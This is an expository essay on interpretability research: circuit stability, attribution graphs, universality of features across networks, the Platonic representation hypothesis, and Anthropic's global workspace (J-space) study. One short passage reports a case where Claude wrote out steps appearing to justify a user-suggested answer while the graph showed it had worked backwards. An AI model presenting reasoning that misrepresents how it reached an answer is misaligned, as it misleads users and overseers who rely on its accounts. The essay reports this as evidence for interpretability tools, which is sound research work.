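If a circuit explains how a model does a task, most of its parts should recur across examples of the task, and they should matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both properties on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated effects. A task's circuit was the set of nodes selected for at least half of its examples. They ran the analysis with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, then with individual neurons.

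The table gives their results with EAP-IG. The first column of figures is the median share of an example's nodes that belong to the task's circuit. The second is how many more percentage points of accuracy a model loses on a task when researchers ablate that task's circuit instead of another task's.

| Nodes | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
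| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

A second method for estimating effects gave the same broad contrast. The circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent, but ablating the addition circuit, for example, damaged other tasks about as much as ablating their own circuits did.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so a circuit with 10% of the nodes has about 23. Under EAP-IG, more than 90% of the nodes in Gemma circuits were MLP blocks. These circuits therefore contained most of the model's MLP blocks, which partly explains why every task needed them. The result was similar but less extreme in the models with more heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 nodes belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP blocks.

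The low figure for neurons is less of a problem for circuits than it seems, because a tenth of a model's neurons is more than 20,000, and 3.9% of that tenth is still around a thousand. Ablating these recurring neurons usually damaged performance on the task much more than ablating a random set of the same size, although on indirect object identification it made no difference. Most tasks therefore seem to have a core of task-specific neurons, along with many others that matter only for particular examples.

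In Li and Subramani's preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, the latents of sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The two estimation methods also identified different nodes as important. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either. For circuits of heads and blocks, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had an index of 0.56.

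### Can a circuit be made stable?

Other choices that seem minor can have equally large effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing two settings of EAP-IG, including how it combines scores from different examples, lowered the overlap index with a typical circuit to 0.086. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges each share only about 16. According to a later paper's summary of this work, rewording the prompts also changed the circuits markedly.

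Some of this variation may be genuine. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that gives steadier circuits than EAP-IG when researchers draw new examples from the same template, but the paper argues that different templates activate distinct circuits. If so, a single circuit for all templates would be a mixture of these circuits. But circuits can look distinct and still do the same thing, as in the copying study. To learn whether these circuits do different things, researchers would have to test each template's circuit on the other templates.

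Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. Their procedure deletes a random selection of the examples, runs an ordinary search on the rest, and repeats this many times. A node or edge enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If it is absent from more than that share, the procedure excludes it, and otherwise it makes no decision. With high confidence, the decisions it does make would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

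r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

and p is the probability of deleting each example. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, r is 5.

In the team's experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2, these circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and usually at least as accurate. The gains in accuracy were largest on unfamiliar kinds of image. For example, a circuit for recognising crocodiles kept a neuron that responds to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds, which presumably appeared in some of the photographs.

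The guarantee covers small changes to a dataset, such as five substitutions, but not rewording every prompt, which would replace every example. It also ensures only that the result is stable, not that it is correct. If a search makes the same mistake on nearly every selection of examples, the procedure will certify the mistake. In the four-neuron XOR network, for example, a search that always tried to remove p first would always return r and s.

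### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic's study of the Dallas prompt used a different kind of circuit, in which the nodes are latents and each graph covers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The method starts with a transcoder, which reads an MLP block's input and approximates the block's output using only a few active latents. A sparse autoencoder instead rebuilds the activations at one point in a model, so it doesn't show how the block turned its input into its output. In the cross-layer transcoder that the team used, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. Substituting this transcoder for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, which computes with latents where the original computes with neurons.

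The replacement is imperfect, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's output. Each difference becomes an error node, which can influence later nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produced it. The team also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on every other position, at their values in the original run. They do the same for the factors by which the model rescales its activations.

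With all this fixed, the influence of one latent on another becomes linear. If latent i has activity aᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the total strength of its connections to latent j, the input to j is

Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ + contributions from error nodes and input words + a constant.

Each term aᵢwᵢⱼ is the weight of an edge. The team removes weak edges and nodes, and groups latents with related labels by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activates latents for Texas, and "capital" activates latents that promote the names of capitals. Together, these latents raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to latents for saying "Austin", so the model seems to combine the two-step route with a memorised shortcut.

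Lindsey and colleagues then tested the Texas latents in Claude itself. When they suppressed these latents and activated the California latents they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions of this work by researchers from five organisations. The software package *circuit-tracer* makes these graphs for any model that already has transcoders, so outsiders can try the method on open models.

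### Which interventions could have failed?

On the prompt an attribution graph is built for, the corrected replacement model is guaranteed to give exactly the original model's output, because error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses. The outputs would match even if the transcoder were useless, although the graph would then consist mostly of error nodes. The share of influence that passes through error nodes is therefore informative about how well the transcoder works, in a way that the matching output is not.

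If a researcher changes one latent in the corrected replacement model and keeps attention, rescaling and errors frozen, the direct effect on the next latent has to match the edge between them. The edge was calculated with the same linear formula, so the test only checks the arithmetic.

The swap to Sacramento was a real test because the later layers of the original model processed the altered activations with their own weights, and the output could have stayed "Austin" or become nonsense. The change to "Sacramento" is good evidence that those layers use the directions as information about which state is involved.

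It is weaker evidence about how the model arrived at Texas. A transcoder's latents don't exist in the original model, so researchers intervene by adding a latent's output directions to the activations. This tests how those directions affect later computation, but not whether the original MLP block computed its output the way the transcoder did.

The XOR example shows how the two could differ. Suppose an MLP block uses only p and q, and a researcher trains a transcoder to imitate it with as little total activity as possible. When both inputs are on, p is 2 and q is 1, so the block's total activity is 3. Using r and s gives the same output with no activity. On every other ordinary input, the two methods are equally active. Training will therefore favor r and s, and the graph will show latents for "a and not b" and "b and not a" that correspond to nothing in the block. Adding either latent's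 output to the original model would still have the expected effect on later layers.

To catch this mistake, a researcher has to change the block's inputs. Setting both inputs to one half makes the real block output 1 and the transcoder output 0. In a language model, the equivalent would be to change an MLP block's input, compute the output with the block's own neurons, and compare it with the transcoder's prediction.

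The method also freezes attention, so the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head moved it there. An intervention that lets attention change may therefore have effects that the graph does not predict. Limits like these help explain why the method gave no satisfying insight for most of the prompts the team tried.

Even with these gaps, a graph can be better evidence than a model's account of its reasoning. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, and Claude wrote out steps that appeared to arrive at it. The graph indicated that Claude had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to the suggested answer. Nobody could have established from the text alone that the written steps misrepresented how Claude reached its answer.

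### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions to work out how much a researcher can claim. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Applied to the Texas step, they look like this:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can tell from the activations which state a prompt is about | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
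| Swapping the activations changes the answer on the tested prompts | The swap affects the answer | Whether this is the only route, and whether other prompts behave alike |
| On this prompt, the model would not have said "Austin" without the Texas latents | The latents were necessary in this case | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. In a typical case, researchers use activation patching to find one circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour, then call it "the circuit" for that behaviour. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to immature terminology.

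They regard counterfactual claims as the hardest to verify. That is clearly true in medicine, where nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing only the Texas latents. It is still hard to decide what else to hold fixed. If attention stays frozen, other components have fewer ways to compensate, so the latents may look more necessary than they are.

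A circuit that reproduces the model's answer to every prompt may not be the only one that does. In the four-neuron XOR network, deleting p and q never changes an answer, and neither does deleting r and s. A researcher has to delete both pairs to discover that the network has two methods. Similarly, before calling a circuit in a language model "the circuit", researchers could ablate it and search for another in the rest of the model.

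## Do different networks develop the same components?

A component that appears in several separately trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one network or one analysis. Looking for it across networks is a harder test than repeating an analysis on one network, because the networks differ.

However, researchers can also find the same components in different networks because the networks share training data or an architecture that favours certain solutions, or because the researchers used the same tool on them. So a match is most informative when the networks have little else in common.

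### Features shared by vision models

In 2020, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision models. They considered this anecdotal evidence for universality, the idea that different networks develop the same features. They had also seen a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of the usual ImageNet, so these features are unlikely to come from a quirk of ImageNet. But all four models were convolutional networks, which reuse their weights across the image, so the shared architecture could still be responsible. Olah and colleagues suspected that universality was true, but couldn't tell whether it extended beyond low-level vision.

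Later work looked for matches more systematically. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues reported "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same visual patterns in vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data. This is broader evidence than four examples, but it doesn't imply that most neurons have matches.

### A similar pattern in the mouse brain

High-low frequency detectors were a candidate for a feature that researchers would find first in artificial networks and then in brains. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, report neurons in mice that resemble them. The team was studying how much an image can change while still exciting the same neuron, and wasn't searching for these detectors.

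The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. They used this model to generate the image that should excite a neuron most, then 20 others as different from one another as possible that should still produce at least 85% of the maximum response. The next day they showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons. The varied images produced 75% of the response to the best one, fairly close to the predicted minimum of 85%.

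Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two. Their response required a fixed pattern on one side, but almost any patch cut from a particular texture worked on the other. Images the team built this way excited the neurons 86% as much as the original varied images did, compared with only 31% for images with texture on both sides.

The resemblance to high-low frequency detectors is in the level of detail each side prefers. In 77% of neurons, the texture side preferred finer detail than the fixed side. The team also took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes. The model predicted that 99% of the neurons would respond most strongly to an image with a boundary. For 39%, the two sides of that boundary differed only in how fine the stripes were. By contrast, most simulated neurons of the standard textbook types preferred a single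 set of stripes.

The evidence for the two-part structure is good, because the team tested it on living neurons. The evidence about boundaries is weaker, because the team showed the striped birds only to its model. That model is a convolutional network fitted to the neurons' responses to ImageNet photographs, so it has a lot in common with the networks in which Olah's team found the detectors. Ding and colleagues draw the parallel only in their discussion and don't directly compare the mouse neurons with artificial ones. They probably knew of the detectors beforehand, since Olah and colleagues had thanked one of them, Sophia Sanborn, for discussing links with neuroscience.

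So this was not a confirmed advance prediction, but it is still better evidence than the same finding in a fifth vision model would be. Nobody trained the mice to classify photographs, and their brains are built very differently from InceptionV1, although both systems have to find the edges of objects.

### Do whole representations converge?

Other researchers compare entire representations without first picking out features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality.

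To compare two models, A and B, they give both the same n items. For each item i, they list the k items that each model places nearest to it, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and count how many appear on both lists:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The method even works for a vision model and a language model, if a photograph and its caption count as the same item.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, but the score for vision and language reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. A score of 0.16 means that two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance among 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot left to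 explain.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Certain training methods make the similarity between two observations, a and b, approach

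log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

plus a constant. This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and descriptions match one to one, these frequencies are the same for both, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how far the two can converge.

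### What survived the tests of 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance if the number of items stays the same. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions many times so that they no longer matched their photographs, repeated the whole search for each shuffle, and counted only similarity that exceeded the results of 95% of the shuffles.

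This made a large difference to measures that compare similarities across all the items at once. For one such measure, CKA, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near one another, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. They built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. Agreement on this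 measure still rose with capability after the correction. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened for both neighbours and trees.

The tree is less global than it sounds, because at least half of its links must join an item to its nearest neighbour. The distance requirement is also severe. You and colleagues weight each shared link by

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are the rescaled distances in the two models. At their middle setting, τ = 0.01, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to less than 0.0001. Their stricter tests therefore show that models don't agree almost exactly on distances, which leaves room for rough agreement.

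The most damaging criticism is that the comparisons used too few items. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues point out that among 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may be quite unlike it because the set contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models of the same kind still had overlaps of 35% to 62% on the larger sets.

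An overlap of 0.8% is still far above chance, and agreement stayed stable as the set grew when the researchers always counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. Vision and language models evidently agree on broad categories. But ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found may be just this broad agreement. Koepke and colleagues also found that, contrary to the 2024 trend, recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer align better with vision models.

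Another test is whether one model can use another's representation. In model stitching, researchers run the first part of one network, convert its activations with a simple learned map, and feed them into the later part of another network. Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that this worked better for the early layers of vision models than for later ones. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that stitched models of a simulated environment could still plan successfully in several cases, although the architecture limited how far the models converged. Successful stitching shows that the second network can use the information from the first, but Koepke and colleagues cite work in which models could still be stitched together even though their representations were misaligned.

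Even perfect alignment between models' representations would not show that the models had converged on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the further claim that they converge on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical comparisons can't determine what a representation is about. For example, if two models both treat cats and cat-shaped cushions alike, their agreement doesn't establish whether the representation they share stands for cats or for anything cat-shaped.

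Even perfect alignment between two models would not identify their features. Suppose that the models' representations are identical except for a rotation. Every direction in the first model then has a counterpart in the second that takes the same value on every input. This is true of a "Texas" direction and also of an arbitrary mixture of Texas and Tuesday, so the match would not show which directions are the parts.

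That would require matches between individual features. In language models, the latents that track position in a line are one promising case, and T-Tech also found them in open models. But these latents are probably pieces of a curve, so the models may share the curve rather than the individual latents.

### One task, several algorithms

The clearest evidence against universality comes from small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 5 = 3. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58 in this way. Earlier work had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 450°, or 90° after a full turn, which is the position of 3. The network can do this with the identity

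cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

which requires it to multiply. The attention mechanism can do the multiplication.

When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could no longer multiply, networks still learned the task, but by a method that the team named the pizza. It averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives the point halfway between them:

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

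For 1 and 2, the midpoint is at 45°, near the edge of the circle. For 10 and 5, it is at 225°, close to the centre. Both points are on the same line through the centre, as are the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 3. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, but their answers differ. A pizza network should therefore be less confident when its inputs are far apart on the circle, while a clock network's confidence shouldn't depend on that distance. The networks with fixed attention were less confident on distant inputs, as expected of pizza networks. They compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Accuracy was 33% with one circle alone and 91% with three.

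Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention a network could use. As the amount increased, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and some seemed to use both. Only 34% of the one-layer networks in the experiment arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left mostly unexplained. All these networks learned the same task from the same data, so the task and data together don't determine which algorithm a network learns.

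### Are they versions of one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

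On their account, each neuron responds to the inputs in a wave that repeats a certain number of times around the circle, so it is active for only some of the possible answers. Neurons with other frequencies are active for different sets of answers, and the network outputs the answer with the most support overall. The sets have blurred edges, unlike those in the theorem, so the method also works for prime numbers such as 59.

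If this account is correct, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the circle. McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in clock networks, pizza networks and other designs. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings were an exception, because they used every available frequency.

So the common algorithm is more than a label for doing addition. But it doesn't explain everything the narrower accounts do, such as why a pizza network's outputs are less confident when it adds numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Almost any two methods for the same task will look alike if the description is abstract enough. Anyone claiming universality should therefore specify the level of description and what that description predicts.

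A related dispute concerns groups, a mathematical concept that covers both modular addition and ways of reordering a list. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks represent each member of a group as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the clock adds angles. Stander and colleagues then trained networks on reorderings under identical conditions, but found instead that the networks sort the reorderings into classes called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every reordering that moves the first item to third place.

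These two teams disagreed about the algorithm in the same kind of network. Until researchers can settle such disagreements, they will find it hard to establish whether two different networks share an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues argue that the coset account fits their own, because their blurred sets generalise cosets, but they only conjecture universality across all groups.

### At which level do networks agree?

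Networks seem to be most alike in the coarse geometry of their representations. Vision models closely resemble one another in this respect, as do language models, and the two kinds share broad categories. Algorithms may also recur, at least when researchers describe them abstractly. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, as evidence that the algorithms in language models' circuits stay relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes even when different components carry them out. An attention head in one model may thus have no exact counterpart in another, even though some other head does the same job.

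The best evidence that individual features recur across networks still comes from early vision, and researchers know much less about whether abstract features recur. There is least reason to expect different networks to have the same exact wiring. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks with the same architecture often reach the same region of possible weights, once their neurons are reordered to match. But a region contains many different settings of the weights, and the weights of networks with different architectures don't correspond one to one.

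Some shared causes are compatible with a feature being real. For example, a realist would expect networks to develop curve detectors because photographs contain curves. A shared cause weakens the case for a feature when it is peculiar to one dataset, such as ImageNet's many dogs, or to one architecture or tool. Researchers can check for this by changing the data, the architecture and the tool one at a time.

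Finding the same parts in different networks also can't show that they are the right way to divide a structure, because a sparse autoencoder might split the same continuous curve into separate latents in every model.

A component that doesn't recur across networks can still be real. Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not use the clock, but some did, and in those networks the clock account correctly predicts how the output depends on the inputs. To know how a particular model works, we need evidence about that model, whether or not other models work the same way.

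## What does the "global workspace" finding show?

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported on a search inside the language model Claude, guided by a theory about brains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of directions that hold unspoken intermediate results and make them available to many later computations. The grid cells that modellers found in trained networks turned out to depend on the modellers' own choices, so we need to ask how much of this finding the method guaranteed.

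### A theory about brains

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain is made up of specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The workspace holds little at a time, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

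The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, commented on the Anthropic paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They describe a signature of entry into the workspace that they call ignition. When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, brain activity jumps after about a quarter of a second into a sustained and widespread state. A stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness produces the jump on only some trials.

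Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They took five functional properties from the theory and looked for representations that have them:

1. Report: the model can put them into words when asked.
2. Directed modulation: the model can call them up or hold them back on instruction.
3. Internal reasoning: they carry the unspoken steps of a calculation or inference.
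4. Flexible generalisation: many different operations can use the same representation.
5. Selectivity: routine processing does not depend on them.

The researchers searched for representations with the first property and then tested those representations for the other four.

### The Jacobian lens

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, named after the table of derivatives that records how each output of a calculation responds to a tiny change in each input. It starts from the residual stream at some layer ℓ and position t in a text, a vector written h(ℓ, t). The researchers calculate how a tiny change to this vector would change the final layer's vector, both at the same position and at every later position t′. They then average the result over positions and over a thousand prompts:

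J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J(ℓ), rescale it, and apply W, the matrix with which the model itself turns its final vector into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(J(ℓ)h).

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later.

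The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in one text. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three prompts, and the score of "eight" by 3, 0 and 0. In the first prompt, which might be a question about legs, the direction raises "eight" more than "spider". On average it raises "spider" by 2 and "eight" by 1, so the lens labels it "spider".

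An older tool, the logit lens, applies W directly to the earlier layer, as if every layer used the same coordinates. It agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last layers. In earlier layers, the logit lens often returns fragments, while the Jacobian lens still returns sensible words.

### Defining the J-space

The lens gives every token a direction at every layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions can add up to any activation in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the activations that are sums of only a few token directions with no negative coefficients. They usually allow up to 25 directions and call this limit "somewhat arbitrary".

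The limit on the number of token directions has some basis. The researchers rebuilt activations from increasing numbers of token directions, and found that after about 25, adding another typically helped less than adding a random direction. At that size, the J-space explained some variance beyond what random directions could, but this was less than 10% of the total in every layer. A different limit gives a different J-space, though, and even at a fixed limit, an activation may have several decompositions that fit almost equally well.

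Researchers have fewer choices to make with the lens than with a sparse autoencoder, which needs a second round of training and a separate step to label its latents. But the vocabulary limits which concepts can have a direction. When Claude had to infer "photosynthesis", which is several tokens long, the lens could show only "phot".

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports the opposite case in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When applied to Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with many Chinese tokens in its vocabulary, the lens showed single tokens that mean "what does it mean" at puns, lines of verse and other ambiguous text. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made Qwen less likely to detect a pun. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have something similar, but that the lens cannot show it because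 they have no single token for it.

### Saying a word and using a concept

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions in the activation and changed nothing else, Claude answered "rugby". The method nearly guarantees this result, because the lens selects directions by their tendency to make the model say particular words.

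The result is more informative when the swapped word isn't the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude answered "6", so some later step must have used the altered direction to look up a number of legs. By construction, adding the "ant" direction should make Claude more likely to say "ant", but nothing in the lens's definition requires later steps to use the direction in this way.

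Swaps of this kind produced the right new answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used for most of the experiments. The best example is the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for which the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced 21 with 63, the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7) rose sharply. When they replaced 42 with 63, the probability of 70 (63 + 7) rose. The same number had different effects depending on which intermediate result it replaced.

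However, the lens showed only part of the calculation. Swapping the 4 or the 17 made almost no difference, so Claude seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

The researchers also tested the J-space against the rest of the activation. They averaged Claude's activations over many prompts that imply the same concept, such as China, and split the average into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61% of trials, although it held 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder worked on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space. The J-space directions were chosen for their influence on the output, so they were bound to have some advantage in this comparison. But the remainder's effect depended largely on the J-space, which suggests that these directions are part of the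 usual route to the answer.

### One representation, many uses

If many operations use the same representation, changing it should change all their results. The researchers replaced Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China", making the same change for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude's answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 of its 192 swaps succeeded. Swaps of countries worked best, succeeding in 42 of 48 cases. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for the public, gives only the example of France. None of the swaps of number words worked. Claude might still have a shared representation of small numbers that doesn't line up with the number tokens, but the failures limit the evidence for general broadcasting to certain kinds of concept.

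The evidence for deliberate control is also mixed. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared and then "seven". But mentioning the topic without telling Claude to think about it had nearly the same effect. Telling Claude that the topic was irrelevant reduced the topic's presence well below that level, so there is clearer evidence that Claude can suppress a concept than that it can bring one to mind.

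### Information that Claude uses without the J-space

The test of selectivity that Anthropic emphasises most used eight passages of text. In one Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French when asked about its language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when told to, and could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the text.

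The researchers made this swap only at the words of the question and left the Spanish passage unchanged. Claude could still have taken the language from the passage through attention, which gives it access to earlier text. The result shows that Claude doesn't need the label "Spanish" at the question's words to write Spanish, but the label could still play a part elsewhere.

Counting characters is a clearer example. When Claude only had to continue a text with lines of limited width, it broke the lines in about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When Claude was asked only for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The swap never affected where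 Claude broke lines.

The earlier study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks this count on a curve in about six dimensions. The two results suggest that Claude can hold the same information in two forms, one for a routine job and another for answering questions about it. The J-space can't include every feature that Claude computes with, because the lens does not show the curve during ordinary writing, and the curve is one of the best-supported features in any language model.

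### What happens without the J-space

To suppress the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active token directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say. Over the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

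The results don't divide neatly between higher and lower functions, although Anthropic concludes in its public summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Claude also did much worse on trivia questions, many of which need only one remembered fact. The tasks it could still do well usually involve choosing among given options or finding a phrase in the text, whereas many of the tasks it did worse on require it to produce its own words. Removing directions that lead to words might simply make it harder for Claude to find the right word.

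One result counts against this explanation. Claude coped much better with mathematical word problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately, even though writing it out takes far more words. This makes sense if the J-space holds intermediate results, because Claude can write them down instead. So the harm to reasoning seems real, but the list of affected tasks doesn't measure reasoning alone.

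### What Nanda accepted and could replicate

Nanda, whom Anthropic had asked for a public review, accepts that Claude has a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. Nanda had expected something like this. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to keep the 7 somewhere, and the residual stream is the only channel between layers. If many circuits produce and use a concept, it is efficient for them to share one direction for it, though a concept that only one circuit needs could have a private direction.

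Nanda found an experiment with a couplet among the most convincing evidence. Claude was about to end the couplet with "the coming fight", but when the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", it wrote "the morning light" instead. Changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it, which would be hard to explain if the direction only made Claude more likely to say "light".

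On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept in Claude took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that Claude represents the country before it has the capital. This is evidence against a simpler explanation that Nanda also considered, in which a model adds a general "French" direction to a "capital city" direction and gets Paris without representing France as a separate step. Swapping France would then be just a weaker way of swapping Paris, and there would be no reason to expect it to take effect earlier.

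The replication on Qwen did not reproduce that result. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The tests with rhymes and arithmetic also failed, though Nanda thinks errors in the replication or the weaker model could explain this. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words succeeded, and those on verbal report and deliberate control had weaker but positive results. Nanda describes the core claims as replicated. That seems fair for the claim that the lens finds meaningful concepts in another model, but the best evidence that a model reasons with those concepts still comes from tests on Claude.

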